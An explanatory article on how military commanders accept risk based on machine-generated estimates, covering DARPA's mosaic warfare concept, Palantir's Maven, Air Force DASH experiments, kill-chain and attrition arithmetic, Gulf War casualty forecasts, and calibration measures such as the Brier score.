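# How military commanders accept risk on machine-generated estimates

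## Who accepts the risk and who calculates it

Military commanders order operations that may fail or may kill their own troops or civilians. *Risk acceptance* is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead despite a known remaining risk. Commanders often work from a *risk estimate*, a stated probability or expected number for a future outcome of the operation, often computed by a model. Some US military planners want to further separate the person who decides from the source of the numbers by having software assemble forces and propose plans while a human commander chooses which risks to take.

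Suppose a commander must disable a coastal missile battery before a convoy passes at dawn. Planning software offers her three courses of action (COAs), which are proposed plans that state which forces do what, how and when. The figures are imaginary.

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected own deaths | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level attack by crewed aircraft | 85% | 2 | 1 |
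| Missile salvo from ships offshore | 80% | 0.1 | 9 |
| Small groups of drones | 55% | 0 | 1 |

Risk to mission is the chance of failing at the task, which she can work out from the chance of success. It is 15% for the crewed aircraft and 45% for the drones. Risk to force is the chance of losing her own people and equipment, though the table counts only deaths. Collateral harm is death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, incidental to an attack on a military target. No plan is best on all three measures. The salvo spares her aircrews but kills more civilians, while the drones spare nearly everyone but have only a 55% chance of success.

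An expected number is an average over many imagined repetitions, so a commander who sees only that number cannot tell very different risks apart. Nine expected civilian deaths might mean that about nine people die almost every time, or that there is a 10% chance that ninety people die in a crowded shelter and a 90% chance that nobody does.

The probabilities may also be wrong. Estimates are well *calibrated* when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of events given an 80% probability happen. If plans rated at 85% succeed only 55% of the time, and the rating for the drones is accurate, the crewed attack protects the convoy no better than the drones do, and two more people die. The law of war limits how the commander may weigh aircrew lives against civilian lives, but leaves that judgment to her. Whether the 85% is accurate is a question of fact, which she cannot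 settle before dawn.

### Mosaic warfare

In mosaic warfare, this division of labor is part of the design of the whole force. The concept comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) developed it in detail in *Mosaic Warfare*, a DARPA-sponsored report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a US defense policy institute.

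A modern destroyer or strike fighter carries its own sensors, weapons and means of command. Such units are powerful but expensive, so the United States has few of them and has to protect each one. Under mosaic warfare, the military would replace some of them with larger numbers of simpler units and recombine those units during an operation. A frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. The aim is to decide faster and better than the enemy and to confront it with more possibilities than it can follow.

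A force of this kind has too many pieces for an ordinary staff to manage by hand. Clark and colleagues therefore pair human command with a "machine-enabled control system", software that matches available units to the commander's tasks and proposes plans. They also expect enemy jamming to cut junior leaders off from headquarters, and they want the software to replace the planning staff those leaders would lack. The officer who has to accept the risk may then have nobody at hand who could calculate the odds independently.

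### From task order to chosen plan

The commander first forms an overall approach from her own strategy and her superiors' intent, then enters task orders through a computer interface. In the version CSBA built for its wargames, a task order included each task's nature, context, priority, timing, location and risk tolerance. The commander also selects an estimate of the enemy force's size and effectiveness.

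That selection affects everything the software calculates afterwards, because a chance of success always depends on some assumption about the enemy, and here the commander chooses it. If she picks an estimate that understates the enemy's strength, the software will overstate each plan's chance of success, and her guess will look like the software's finding.

Next the control system identifies which forces are in communication, and the commander chooses the ones she is willing to commit. The software then runs something like an auction, in which each unit "bids" on a task by sending data such as its distance from the operation, speed, material condition and likelihood of success. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app, which assigns a trip to the driver with a suitable car who can reach the passenger soonest. This is the second point at which the process uses probability,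 this time for a single drone or ship and before any complete plan exists.

The system assembles candidate plans from the bids and simulates them. A finished COA lists the force package, tactics and movements for every simultaneous task. CSBA's wargame version offered three COAs a turn. A human staff can work through only a few combinations, but the software could in principle examine all of them and find plans that no doctrine contains.

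Clark and colleagues add that some of these unfamiliar plans may have a lower probability of success than traditional tactics but do better in practice, because the enemy would not expect them. If so, the displayed probability does not account for surprise. But when a simulator's errors vary from plan to plan, an exhaustive search for the highest scores tends to select plans whose odds the simulator has overstated.

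The commander and her staff then check the courses of action against strategy and higher guidance. She may choose one, or change her task orders and run the system again, which takes more time. Once she has chosen, human staff issue the orders, though Clark and colleagues would later let the software do this. The units report back when they finish, sometimes with an assessment of the damage. Those reports can be used to check calibration if somebody stores them with the probabilities the commander saw beforehand.

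### A learned chance of success

The most explicit proposal for a machine-made probability concerns the simulation step. Detailed physical or statistical models of combat are slow, and Clark and colleagues point out that a model that runs for minutes can't help with a decision that must be made in seconds. They suggest that machine learning could predict more quickly how likely a course of action is to carry out the commander's orders. The machine learning model would compare the proposed plan with past actions by the same force, or by other friendly forces, against a particular opponent.

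Such a model could learn from data from friendly systems operating in representative environments, without full technical knowledge of every weapon on both sides. It could then predict results for "different, but categorically similar" forces in new situations, so its predictions would depend on how closely those forces resemble the ones in the training data. Clark and colleagues give the example of electronic warfare against air defense radars, where data are scarce and may come from emulated or simulated radars. A commander about to send aircraft against real radars could therefore be relying on a probability based on such data.

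They also acknowledge that such predictions are hard to trace back to the input data, and call for an explanation with each one, such as a diagram of the plan's movements and communications. A commander could see from a diagram what the plan involves, but she would learn little about whether plans rated at 70% succeed seven times in ten.

None of this machinery existed in 2020. Clark and colleagues assumed for their wargames that engineers had solved logistics, communications, autonomy and machine control, and they used a simplified stand-in without the modeling a real control system would have. The stand-in gave each COA a "figure of merit", a unitless number that combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with the plan's fit to the commander's criteria. Players relied on this number to choose among plans, though Clark and colleagues caution that it was not a true measure of capability.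 Because it was not a probability, it could not be checked against a record of successes and failures.

The wargames could not have tested calibration in any case. The enemy followed a script that the organizers could adjust, and a deterministic model decided each turn, so the same plan in the same conditions always had the same result. CSBA wanted this so that it could rerun turns afterwards and examine choices the players had not made. But such a model produces no spread of outcomes to compare with a stated probability of 80%.

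The three kinds of estimate also receive uneven attention. Estimates of success appear throughout the process, from bids to COAs. Losses appear mainly as something a commander can accept more easily when the units are small and uncrewed. The command process has no step for estimating civilian harm, so nothing in it corresponds to the last column of the imaginary table above.

A follow-up report from the Hudson Institute, another US policy institute, questions whether a commander should always choose the plan most likely to succeed. It contrasts "forecast-centric" planning, in which she promptly adopts that plan, with keeping as many options open as possible. Committing early uses up forces she might need later. On that view, a plan with a 70% chance of success that leaves three alternatives may be better than one with an 80% chance that leaves none. She would then also need estimates for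 later choices, which are harder to make.

### What is in use in 2026

The software US commanders have is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that describes the system as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform. The system combines drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence, troop records and logistics data.

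Maven's formal standing changed during 2026, though how far is less clear than some accounts suggest. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a March 9 letter in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget, so its funding is steadier than an experiment's. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. On September 22, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still reported the transition as something Feinberg had directed. Vincent wrote in October about wider access for the Marines, as did Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, and neither reported that the Pentagon had completed the transition.

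Maven's use still grew quickly. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. The main cause was the war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. According to Terrill, defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These claims come from officials promoting the system, and "helping" could cover anything from sorting imagery to recommending the weapon.

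Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes public demonstrations in which the user sees yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. An "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes an aircraft or other platform and a munition for each target. The article also cites Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as saying that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One person reading all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each.

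That description does not include a chance of success, an expected loss or an expected number of civilian deaths. Maven may compute such figures or take them from other military software, but it is unclear from public accounts whether commanders see them on its screens, how the software would calculate them or whether anyone has checked them against results. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that relied on Project Maven's algorithms remains classified. The Pentagon has also not disclosed what part, if any, AI played in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

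Fielded software and the CSBA concept therefore overlap only in part. Maven's demonstrators present it as starting from incoming data, marking objects and pairing each target with a weapon. The control system in mosaic warfare would start from a commander's task order and return a whole plan with its likelihood of success. Marking a vehicle that is already there is a different task from predicting what will happen if the commander acts, so good performance at the first is weak evidence of accuracy at the second. The 13,000 targets in Iran do not show that a machine can reliably estimate a plan's chance of success.

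Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Palantir also maintains that people select and approve the targets.

The rules deal less with who calculates the risk than with who accepts it. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. That requirement applies to weapons, not to a program that rates a plan at 80%. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an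 opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The bill would require the Pentagon to apply its AI policy also to software that helps with or materially affects planning operations, developing targets, choosing munitions and recommending whether to engage.

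## How chances of success and expected losses are computed

Analysts usually compute a plan's chance of success from estimates of single events, such as the chance that one missile destroys one launcher. They can multiply these estimates together, put them into equations for how fast two forces destroy each other, simulate the battle many times on a computer, or train a faster model to imitate those simulations. Every method needs a guess about the enemy. In 1991, bad guesses about the Iraqi army led nearly all forecasters to expect far more American casualties than the United States suffered.

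### Probability of kill

*Probability of kill* is the chance that one use of a weapon destroys or disables a particular target. The US military keeps these figures in weapon effectiveness tables, the best known of which are the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals. A planner looks up the figure for the weapon, the type of target and the conditions of the attack. Engineers calculate the entries from test firings and physical models of blast and fragments.

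In a simple calculation, the planner multiplies the chances that the weapon functions, that it hits, and that a hit destroys the target. If those are 95%, 80% and 75%, the probability of kill is 57%. Two such missiles give 1 − 0.43², or about 82%, if they fail independently. If both carry the same wrong coordinates, the second missile does not raise the probability of kill.

The enemy's behavior can change the probability of a kill as much as the weapon does. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) examines the Battle of 73 Easting, a tank fight in the Iraqi desert in February 1991. US crews hit with 182 of 215 shots, or 85%, at ranges of up to 2,000 meters. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around tanks that stood on the surface, and American crews watched their rounds go through the sand and the vehicle and out the other side. The same rounds can't get through enough solid earth to harm a properly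 dug-in tank. A probability of kill for the exposed tanks would therefore be far too high against an army that had identical tanks but dug them in properly.

### Linked failures in a kill chain

To hit the coastal missile battery in the earlier example, the force has to find it, report its position, assign a weapon, bring the weapon into range and destroy the target. The military calls this sequence a *kill chain*. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time once the steps before it have worked, the whole chain works 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59%. Small errors in the estimates for each step also compound. If the true figure for each step is 85%, the chain works only 44% of the time.

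If two chains fail independently, adding a second one with its own sensor, communications and weapon raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 59% to about 83%. Each chain fails 41% of the time, so both fail about 17% of the time.

Now suppose both chains send their reports over the same communications link, which works 90% of the time. The chance that all four remaining steps in a chain work is 0.9⁴, or 66%. When the link is up, the chance that at least one chain succeeds is 1 − 0.34², or 88%. Since the link is up 90% of the time, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.88, or 79%.

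The gap between 83% and 79% widens as the planner adds chains. With ten independent chains, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 7,500. If all ten share one link, that chance is at least 1 in 10. This matters for mosaic warfare, which uses many small units, because Clark and colleagues expect the enemy to disrupt communications among them. Bad weather, a flaw in shared software or a mistaken intelligence report can also make chains fail together. A planner who treats these chains as independent will overstate what the extra units add.

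### Attrition equations

Probability of kill describes a single attack. To estimate losses when two forces keep firing at each other, analysts use attrition equations, the most famous of which come from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. Let B be the number of blue units and R the number of red units. One blue unit destroys red units at rate b, and one red unit destroys blue units at rate r. If everyone can fire at everyone and moves on to a new target after each kill, then

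dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives Lanchester's square law, in which B₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers:

b(B₀² − B²) = r(R₀² − R²).

Blue wins a fight to the finish if bB₀² is greater than rR₀², where B₀ and R₀ are the number of units Blue and Red start with, and b and r measure the quality of each unit. Doubling the number of units therefore quadruples a side's strength, while doubling the quality of each unit only doubles it.

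*Models, Data, And War* (1980), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, compares 20 NATO tanks with 60 Warsaw Pact tanks. Under Lanchester's square law, each NATO tank would have to be nine times as effective as an opposing tank for an even fight. If the analyst instead chose Lanchester's linear law, which is for fighting in which the larger side cannot concentrate its fire, three times would be enough.

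The assumed size of the enemy matters just as much. Before the Gulf War, the firm of Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, assumed that Iraq had 480,000 troops and the US-led coalition had 435,000. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), the coalition had about 540,000 ground troops, and only 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis remained when the ground attack began. Dupuy's model was more elaborate than the square law, but the square law shows the effect more simply. If all soldiers are equally effective, the coalition loses with Dupuy's headcounts but wins with 540,000 troops against 210,000, losing about 42,500 of its own.

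Even that figure is far too high, since US forces had 148 killed and 467 wounded in action. Correcting the headcount alone would not have made the forecast accurate, because the analyst also treated an Iraqi soldier as equal in combat to an American one.

Army staffs also had a cruder tool, a table of daily loss rates from a 1987 field manual. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020), a monograph written at an Army staff college, reproduces the table. It puts the battle losses of a division attacking a defended position at 3.8% of its strength on the first day and 1.9% on each later day. Against a fortified zone, the first-day figure is 6.3%. For a division of 15,000 people attacking an ordinary defended position, a planner would therefore estimate 570 losses on the first day. The percentages come mainly from the First World War and the Korean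 War, and the estimate does not take into account the enemy's numbers, training or morale.

### Repeated random simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation runs the same battle many times, drawing new random numbers in each run to decide events such as whether a radar detects an aircraft or a missile hits. If the attacker succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, the analyst reports an 80% chance of success. The expected loss is the average loss across all runs, and the full set of runs shows how often losses were much worse than average.

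A deterministic model, like the one in CSBA's wargames, replaces chance events with fixed results, often their averages. Suppose a commander fires one missile at each of eight launchers, each missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and she must destroy at least four launchers. A deterministic run gives exactly four destroyed, which counts as success, but with random draws she succeeds only 64% of the time. If she needs five, the deterministic run shows failure, although she would succeed 36% of the time.

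Running a simulation more times reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from describing the enemy wrongly. With 1,000 runs, the sampling error on an 80% result is about two and a half percentage points either way, even if the programmer has described the wrong enemy. Anderson recounts that General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces in the Gulf, ran hundreds of computer wargames between August 1990 and January 1991. Hundreds of runs based on the same mistaken picture of the Iraqi army would give consistent but wrong results.

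Simulations of 73 Easting show how large this effect can be. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, and the Army rebuilt the battle from surveys of the ground and interviews with the participants. They then refought it on a computer with selected facts changed. Biddle reports these results for an American force of 68 armored vehicles:

| Change from the historical battle | US vehicles lost |
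|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis warned of the attack, tanks still above ground | about 2 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in, crews still surprised | 5 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in and crews warned | almost 50 |
| US formation strung out | more than 25 |
| No US thermal sights | 16 |
| No US thermal sights, Iraqis warned | 39 |
| No US thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |

Simulated US losses rise from 2 to almost 50 when the Iraqis prepare as a competent Western army would have, even though each side starts with the same number of tanks in both runs. The increase requires two corrections to the Iraqi preparations, and either one alone makes little difference. An analyst who changed one assumption at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered much. Nobody can check the figure of almost 50 against a real battle, and Biddle accepts that simulation is less realistic than observation. The runs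 still show how strongly the answer depends on what the analyst assumes about enemy skill.

### Fast models that learn from other models

Detailed simulations are slow, so engineers can run the simulator in advance on thousands of combinations of plans, forces and enemies, then train a machine-learning model on the results. The model predicts almost at once what the simulator would show for a new plan.

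At best, such a model reproduces the simulator, including its mistakes. Engineers usually test the model on simulation runs held back from training. A high score on that test shows that the model imitates the simulator well, but the simulator may still be wrong about war. If every training run had included Iraqi tanks above ground and unwarned crews, the model would have learned to predict a loss of about two vehicles in an attack like 73 Easting. It would have had no examples of the defense that destroyed almost 50.

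Training on real operations, as Clark and colleagues suggest, would avoid the simulator's errors, but there are far fewer real operations than simulated ones. Commanders rarely carried out plans that looked bad, so the records contain little about how such plans would have ended. The records also describe past opponents, and the next opponent may be better trained.

### The Gulf War forecasts

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and for the next five months officials and scholars tried to predict the losses in a war to drive the Iraqis out. Most of the figures below come from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016). The official estimates became public through leaks, press reports and later histories.

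| Forecaster | Basis | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and White House officials, reported September 1990 | Reportedly computer wargames | 20,000–30,000 | |
| Barry Posen, political scientist, November | Loss rates from 1944, 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the low case |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings analyst, December | Combat model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
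| Central Command medical staff, December | Not public | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy, December and January | Combat model built on historical battles | 380–16,645, depending on the plan | |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist, January 1991 | Judgment, without a model | | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Army Personnel Command, February 1991 | Not public | 20,000 in the first five days | |
| **Actual result** | | **615** | **148** |

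Official counts of the dead and wounded vary slightly. Biddle calculates that the best published forecast was three times too high and that most were more than ten times too high. Some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200. Mearsheimer's forecast did best in the table, though he gave only a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, which is easier to get right than a precise number.

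Sources disagree about how accurate Dupuy's forecast was. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists his five scenarios. For an air campaign with no ground attack, he expected 380 to 630 casualties. The actual total fell within that range, but the coalition did launch a ground attack. His lowest figure for plans that included one was 1,451, even after he allowed for an error of 50%. The institute, which continues Dupuy's work, concedes in its detailed review that his forecast was too high, but it also claims that he predicted the casualty rate correctly. Anderson credits Dupuy with a forecast of 3,337 casualties and calls it far more accurate than the Army's, although it was more than six times Anderson's own count of 519 actual casualties.

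The forecasts still had some value. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* (2003) points out that nearly all the independent scholars foresaw a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than Korea or Vietnam. The forecasts also influenced the plan, because worry about casualties helped persuade the Bush administration to approve Schwarzkopf's flanking attack with more troops. The early official figures probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. Nobody can know how many casualties that attack would have caused, so the low losses in February do not refute the September forecast. The change of plan does not excuse the Army Personnel Command, which still expected 20,000 casualties in five days shortly before the flanking attack began.

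Anderson argues that casualty forecasts that were too high also added to the risk to the mission, because they led planners to give medical support priority over combat power.

Dupuy reviewed his errors in March 1991 and concluded that he had underestimated the effect of the air campaign, Iraqi surprise, and the coalition's superiority in combat effectiveness. With corrected assumptions, his model gave just under 500 US casualties in the ground war. He did not publish the details, and he already knew the actual result when he made the corrections, so the new estimate was not a test of the model's ability to predict casualties.

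Other explanations put more weight on the Iraqis. Epstein defended his model by telling the Los Angeles Times (1991) that "the Iraqis didn't resist." Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, likewise argues that any account of the war must assess the Iraqi army's size, leadership and morale.

Biddle agrees that the Iraqis fought badly but argues that many of them did fight. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and he estimates that at least 600 of them resisted, more than the entire German army had in Normandy in July 1944. At 73 Easting the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, even counterattacked. Superior American tanks can't alone explain the light American losses, because US Marines in 1960s tanks also had very light losses. Biddle thinks advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than similar mistakes in earlier wars, and skilled crews were able to exploit those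 mistakes.

The evidence for Biddle's account is strongest where Iraqi units are known to have fought, while Epstein's remark fits the conscripts at the border who surrendered in large numbers. On either view, forecasters' main mistake was about how Iraqi soldiers would behave, which they could not have learned by counting tanks and troops. If Biddle is right, better weapons also make losses harder to predict, because the result depends more on whether the enemy makes mistakes.

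### What auditors found about validation

To *validate* a combat model, analysts compare its results with tests, historical battles or other evidence from outside the model. GAO warned in 1980 that this evidence was weak. After reviewing more than 900 technical reports and articles, it judged the scientific understanding of conventional combat "relatively primitive". It added that analysts with the same knowledge could build plausible models that led to very different conclusions, with no way to prove any of them right or wrong.

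GAO (1987) examined three Army simulations. The Army had used two of them to assess a new anti-aircraft gun and the third to assess a portable missile. GAO graded them on 14 factors, such as the choice of input data and the realism of the battlefield. One simulation could not portray a battle of the right size and length for the gun. Another calculated losses only at the end of each period of fighting, which can bias the result. GAO also found little evidence that anyone had compared the three simulations' results with operational tests, historical data or other models, which was a serious weakness in all of them.

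GAO chose these cases to try out its method and drew no conclusion about other simulations. It recommended that the Pentagon consider requiring a statement about validation with every set of results. GAO's record of the recommendation, *DOD Simulations*, lists it as "Closed - Not Implemented".

The Gulf War revived the criticism. In 1991 Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, analysts at the research organization RAND, described military combat modeling as resting on a "base of sand". GAO reported in *Defense Strategy* (2019) that the Pentagon's analysis still did not give senior leaders the support they needed to decide what forces to buy and keep. That report covers long-range planning and the 1987 audit covers weapons purchases, so neither measures the accuracy of the odds a commander sees during an operation. They do show that the Pentagon has relied on models for expensive decisions without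 first establishing that the models were sound, even though it had years to check them, while a commander may have only minutes.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test software that proposes courses of action (COAs). Six company teams and one Air Force team took part in the second and third experiments. In DASH 2, held that summer, crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Developers watched the crews and wrote software to help them, and then crews with the software competed against crews without it.

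Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the series, said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But the ten "weren't necessarily completely viable", he told The War Zone in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He gave the example of a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. In a Pentagon news release on DASH 2, officials rated the software as accurate as humans. They added that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but the teams had not tested that version.

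In September, DASH 3 moved on to larger plans, such as long-range strikes and the transfer of aircraft between bases. American, British and Canadian operators worked with the software in a simulated battle. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said that the software generated courses of action in under a minute and that its best solutions were 97% viable and tactically valid (quoted in Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account). People typically needed about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard.

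The comparison is between the best software and typical human performance, which favors the software. Henley doesn't say who judged viability, what rule they applied, or how many plans there were on either side. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine, or whether they would have agreed with one another. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, which was the source of Claude's example of a bad plan. Staff added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

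The 97% is the share of plans that judges considered workable. Even if that figure were perfectly fair, it would not measure the chance of success, which is how often a plan would achieve its aim against an enemy who fights back. The five-step chain described earlier could pass any reasonable test of viability, since each step is feasible and uses a suitable weapon, and it would still fail 41% of the time. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions", meaning good drafts that needed more work. A commander who took that as an 80% chance of success would be accepting a risk that nobody had estimated.

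To estimate the risk, the Air Force would have to run each plan repeatedly against a range of plausible enemies, and later compare the predictions with real results. It would also have to examine what the plans have in common, because if ten viable plans all depend on the same communications link, the enemy can defeat all of them by jamming it.

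## Whether the probabilities hold in war

Checking a planning tool's odds means comparing its stated probabilities with the results of many operations. Weather forecasters and machine-learning researchers have good methods for this, but the methods only work when there are many outcomes and new cases resemble old ones. In a war, neither may be true.

### Measures of calibration

A *reliability diagram* is a graph of stated probabilities against results. The analyst sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and plots the share of each group that came true. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If it is overconfident, they lie below it. These imaginary figures are for 100 plans:

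| Stated chance of success | Plans | Successes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. The gaps in the table are 5, 10 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20, or 14 points.

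The ECE depends on how the analyst groups the plans. Suppose ten plans rated at 82% all succeed, and seven of ten plans rated at 88% succeed. If all 20 plans are in one group, the average rating and the success rate are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Grouping the plans by rating raises it to 18 points. For this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, uses the Brier score as its main measure.

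The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a perfect score is zero. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 tasks a 90% chance of success, and 70 succeed. Each success adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each failure adds 0.9², or 0.81, for an average of 0.25. A forecast of 70% for every task would have scored 0.21. The overconfident tool did no better than a person who answers 50% every time, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

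A perfectly calibrated tool can still be of little use. The forecast of 70% for every task has an ECE of zero, but it can't help a commander choose among the tasks. Another tool might rate 50 of the tasks at 90%, of which 45 succeed, and the other 50 at 50%, of which 25 succeed. This tool is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.17, better than the first forecast's 0.21, because it has more *resolution*, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures.

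### How few outcomes a war supplies

Suppose that 45 of 50 operations rated 90% likely to succeed do succeed. This matches the rating, but the standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Even if the true rate were only 80%, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of 45 or more successes.

Fifty is also probably more results than a staff would have. The figure of 13,000 targets struck in Iran counts individual targets, while a course of action may combine dozens of strikes, flights and deceptions and yields one result. If a staff spreads 50 such results over ten groups in a reliability diagram, each group has five on average, and the standard error around 90% rises to 13 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the operations are independent. If half of them took place in one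 week against the same badly led enemy brigade, the 50 results provide less information than 50 independent ones would.

Low probabilities are even harder to check. If every operation carries a 1% chance of losing a ship, there is a 61% chance that 50 operations will pass without a loss. That record would look the same if the true chance were one in a million.

### How the conditions change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model was built or trained on and those in which it is used. Some forms of shift are easier for a staff to notice and correct than others.

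The inputs may change, as when a detector trained on drone video of a desert has to work over snow-covered forest. Engineers can often notice this before anything goes wrong, because they can compare the new video with the training video without having to identify the objects in either.

Base rates may change too. A base rate is how common something is in the population being examined. If a staff knows the new base rate, it can correct the probabilities with simple arithmetic.

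The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome may also change. A model whose only inputs were the two sides' tank counts would have given the same forecast for 73 Easting even if the Iraqis had dug in and expected the attack. Often the only way to discover such a change is to see the forecasts fail.

An enemy who adapts can cause all of these shifts on purpose. He can paint his vehicles, scatter decoys among them or change his tactics after he sees what gets hit. Tests before a war cannot measure his response because he has nothing to respond to yet.

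### Base rates and Maven's detection accuracy

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. It examines 1,000 vehicles near a front line, and 200 of them (20%) are real targets. It flags 180 of the targets and 40 of the other 800 vehicles, so 82% of its flags are right.

The same detector then examines 1,000 vehicles in a city, where only 20 (2%) are targets. It flags 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 others, so only 27% of its flags are right. Its error rates are the same as before, but an operator who trusts a flag because most flags were right at the front will now be wrong nearly three times out of four.

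This detector flags 90% of real targets and 5% of other objects, so a target is 18 times as likely to be flagged. The correction multiplies the odds before the flag by 18. In the city, the odds start at 1 to 49 and become 18 to 49, a probability of 27%. The arithmetic takes seconds, but somebody has to know that 2% of the vehicles are targets.

The base rate can also fall during a successful campaign. As strikes destroy real targets and the enemy hides the rest, harmless objects make up more of what the sensors detect. The share of correct flags falls even though the software hasn't changed.

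Public figures for Maven don't allow this calculation. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the first version was about 80% accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week into its combat trials in the Middle East, which began in December 2017. In test results that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

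The two Maven figures don't show that the software got worse, because the tests may have used different objects, sensors and definitions of accuracy. Both are also too old to describe the version in use in 2026. The share of objects correctly identified also doesn't give the false alarm rate, which affects how many of the software's flags are right. Suppose the 60% means that Maven catches 60% of real targets, and 2% of objects are targets. About 20% of its flags are right if it wrongly flags 5% of the non-targets, and about 55% are right if it wrongly flags 1%. An average over many scenes can also hide poor results in particular terrain or weather.

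A detector can be accurate but poorly calibrated. One that is right 84% of the time but reports 99% confidence understates the risk of error to the operator, whereas one that is right only 60% of the time but reports 60% confidence represents that risk correctly.

### Excalibur and Russian jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to its target with GPS. Ukrainian gunners used it successfully until Russian forces learned to jam the signal. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments, which the Washington Post obtained in 2024 and the Sun Journal reprinted, more than 50% of the shells hit their targets in early 2023. That share fell below 10% over the next several months.

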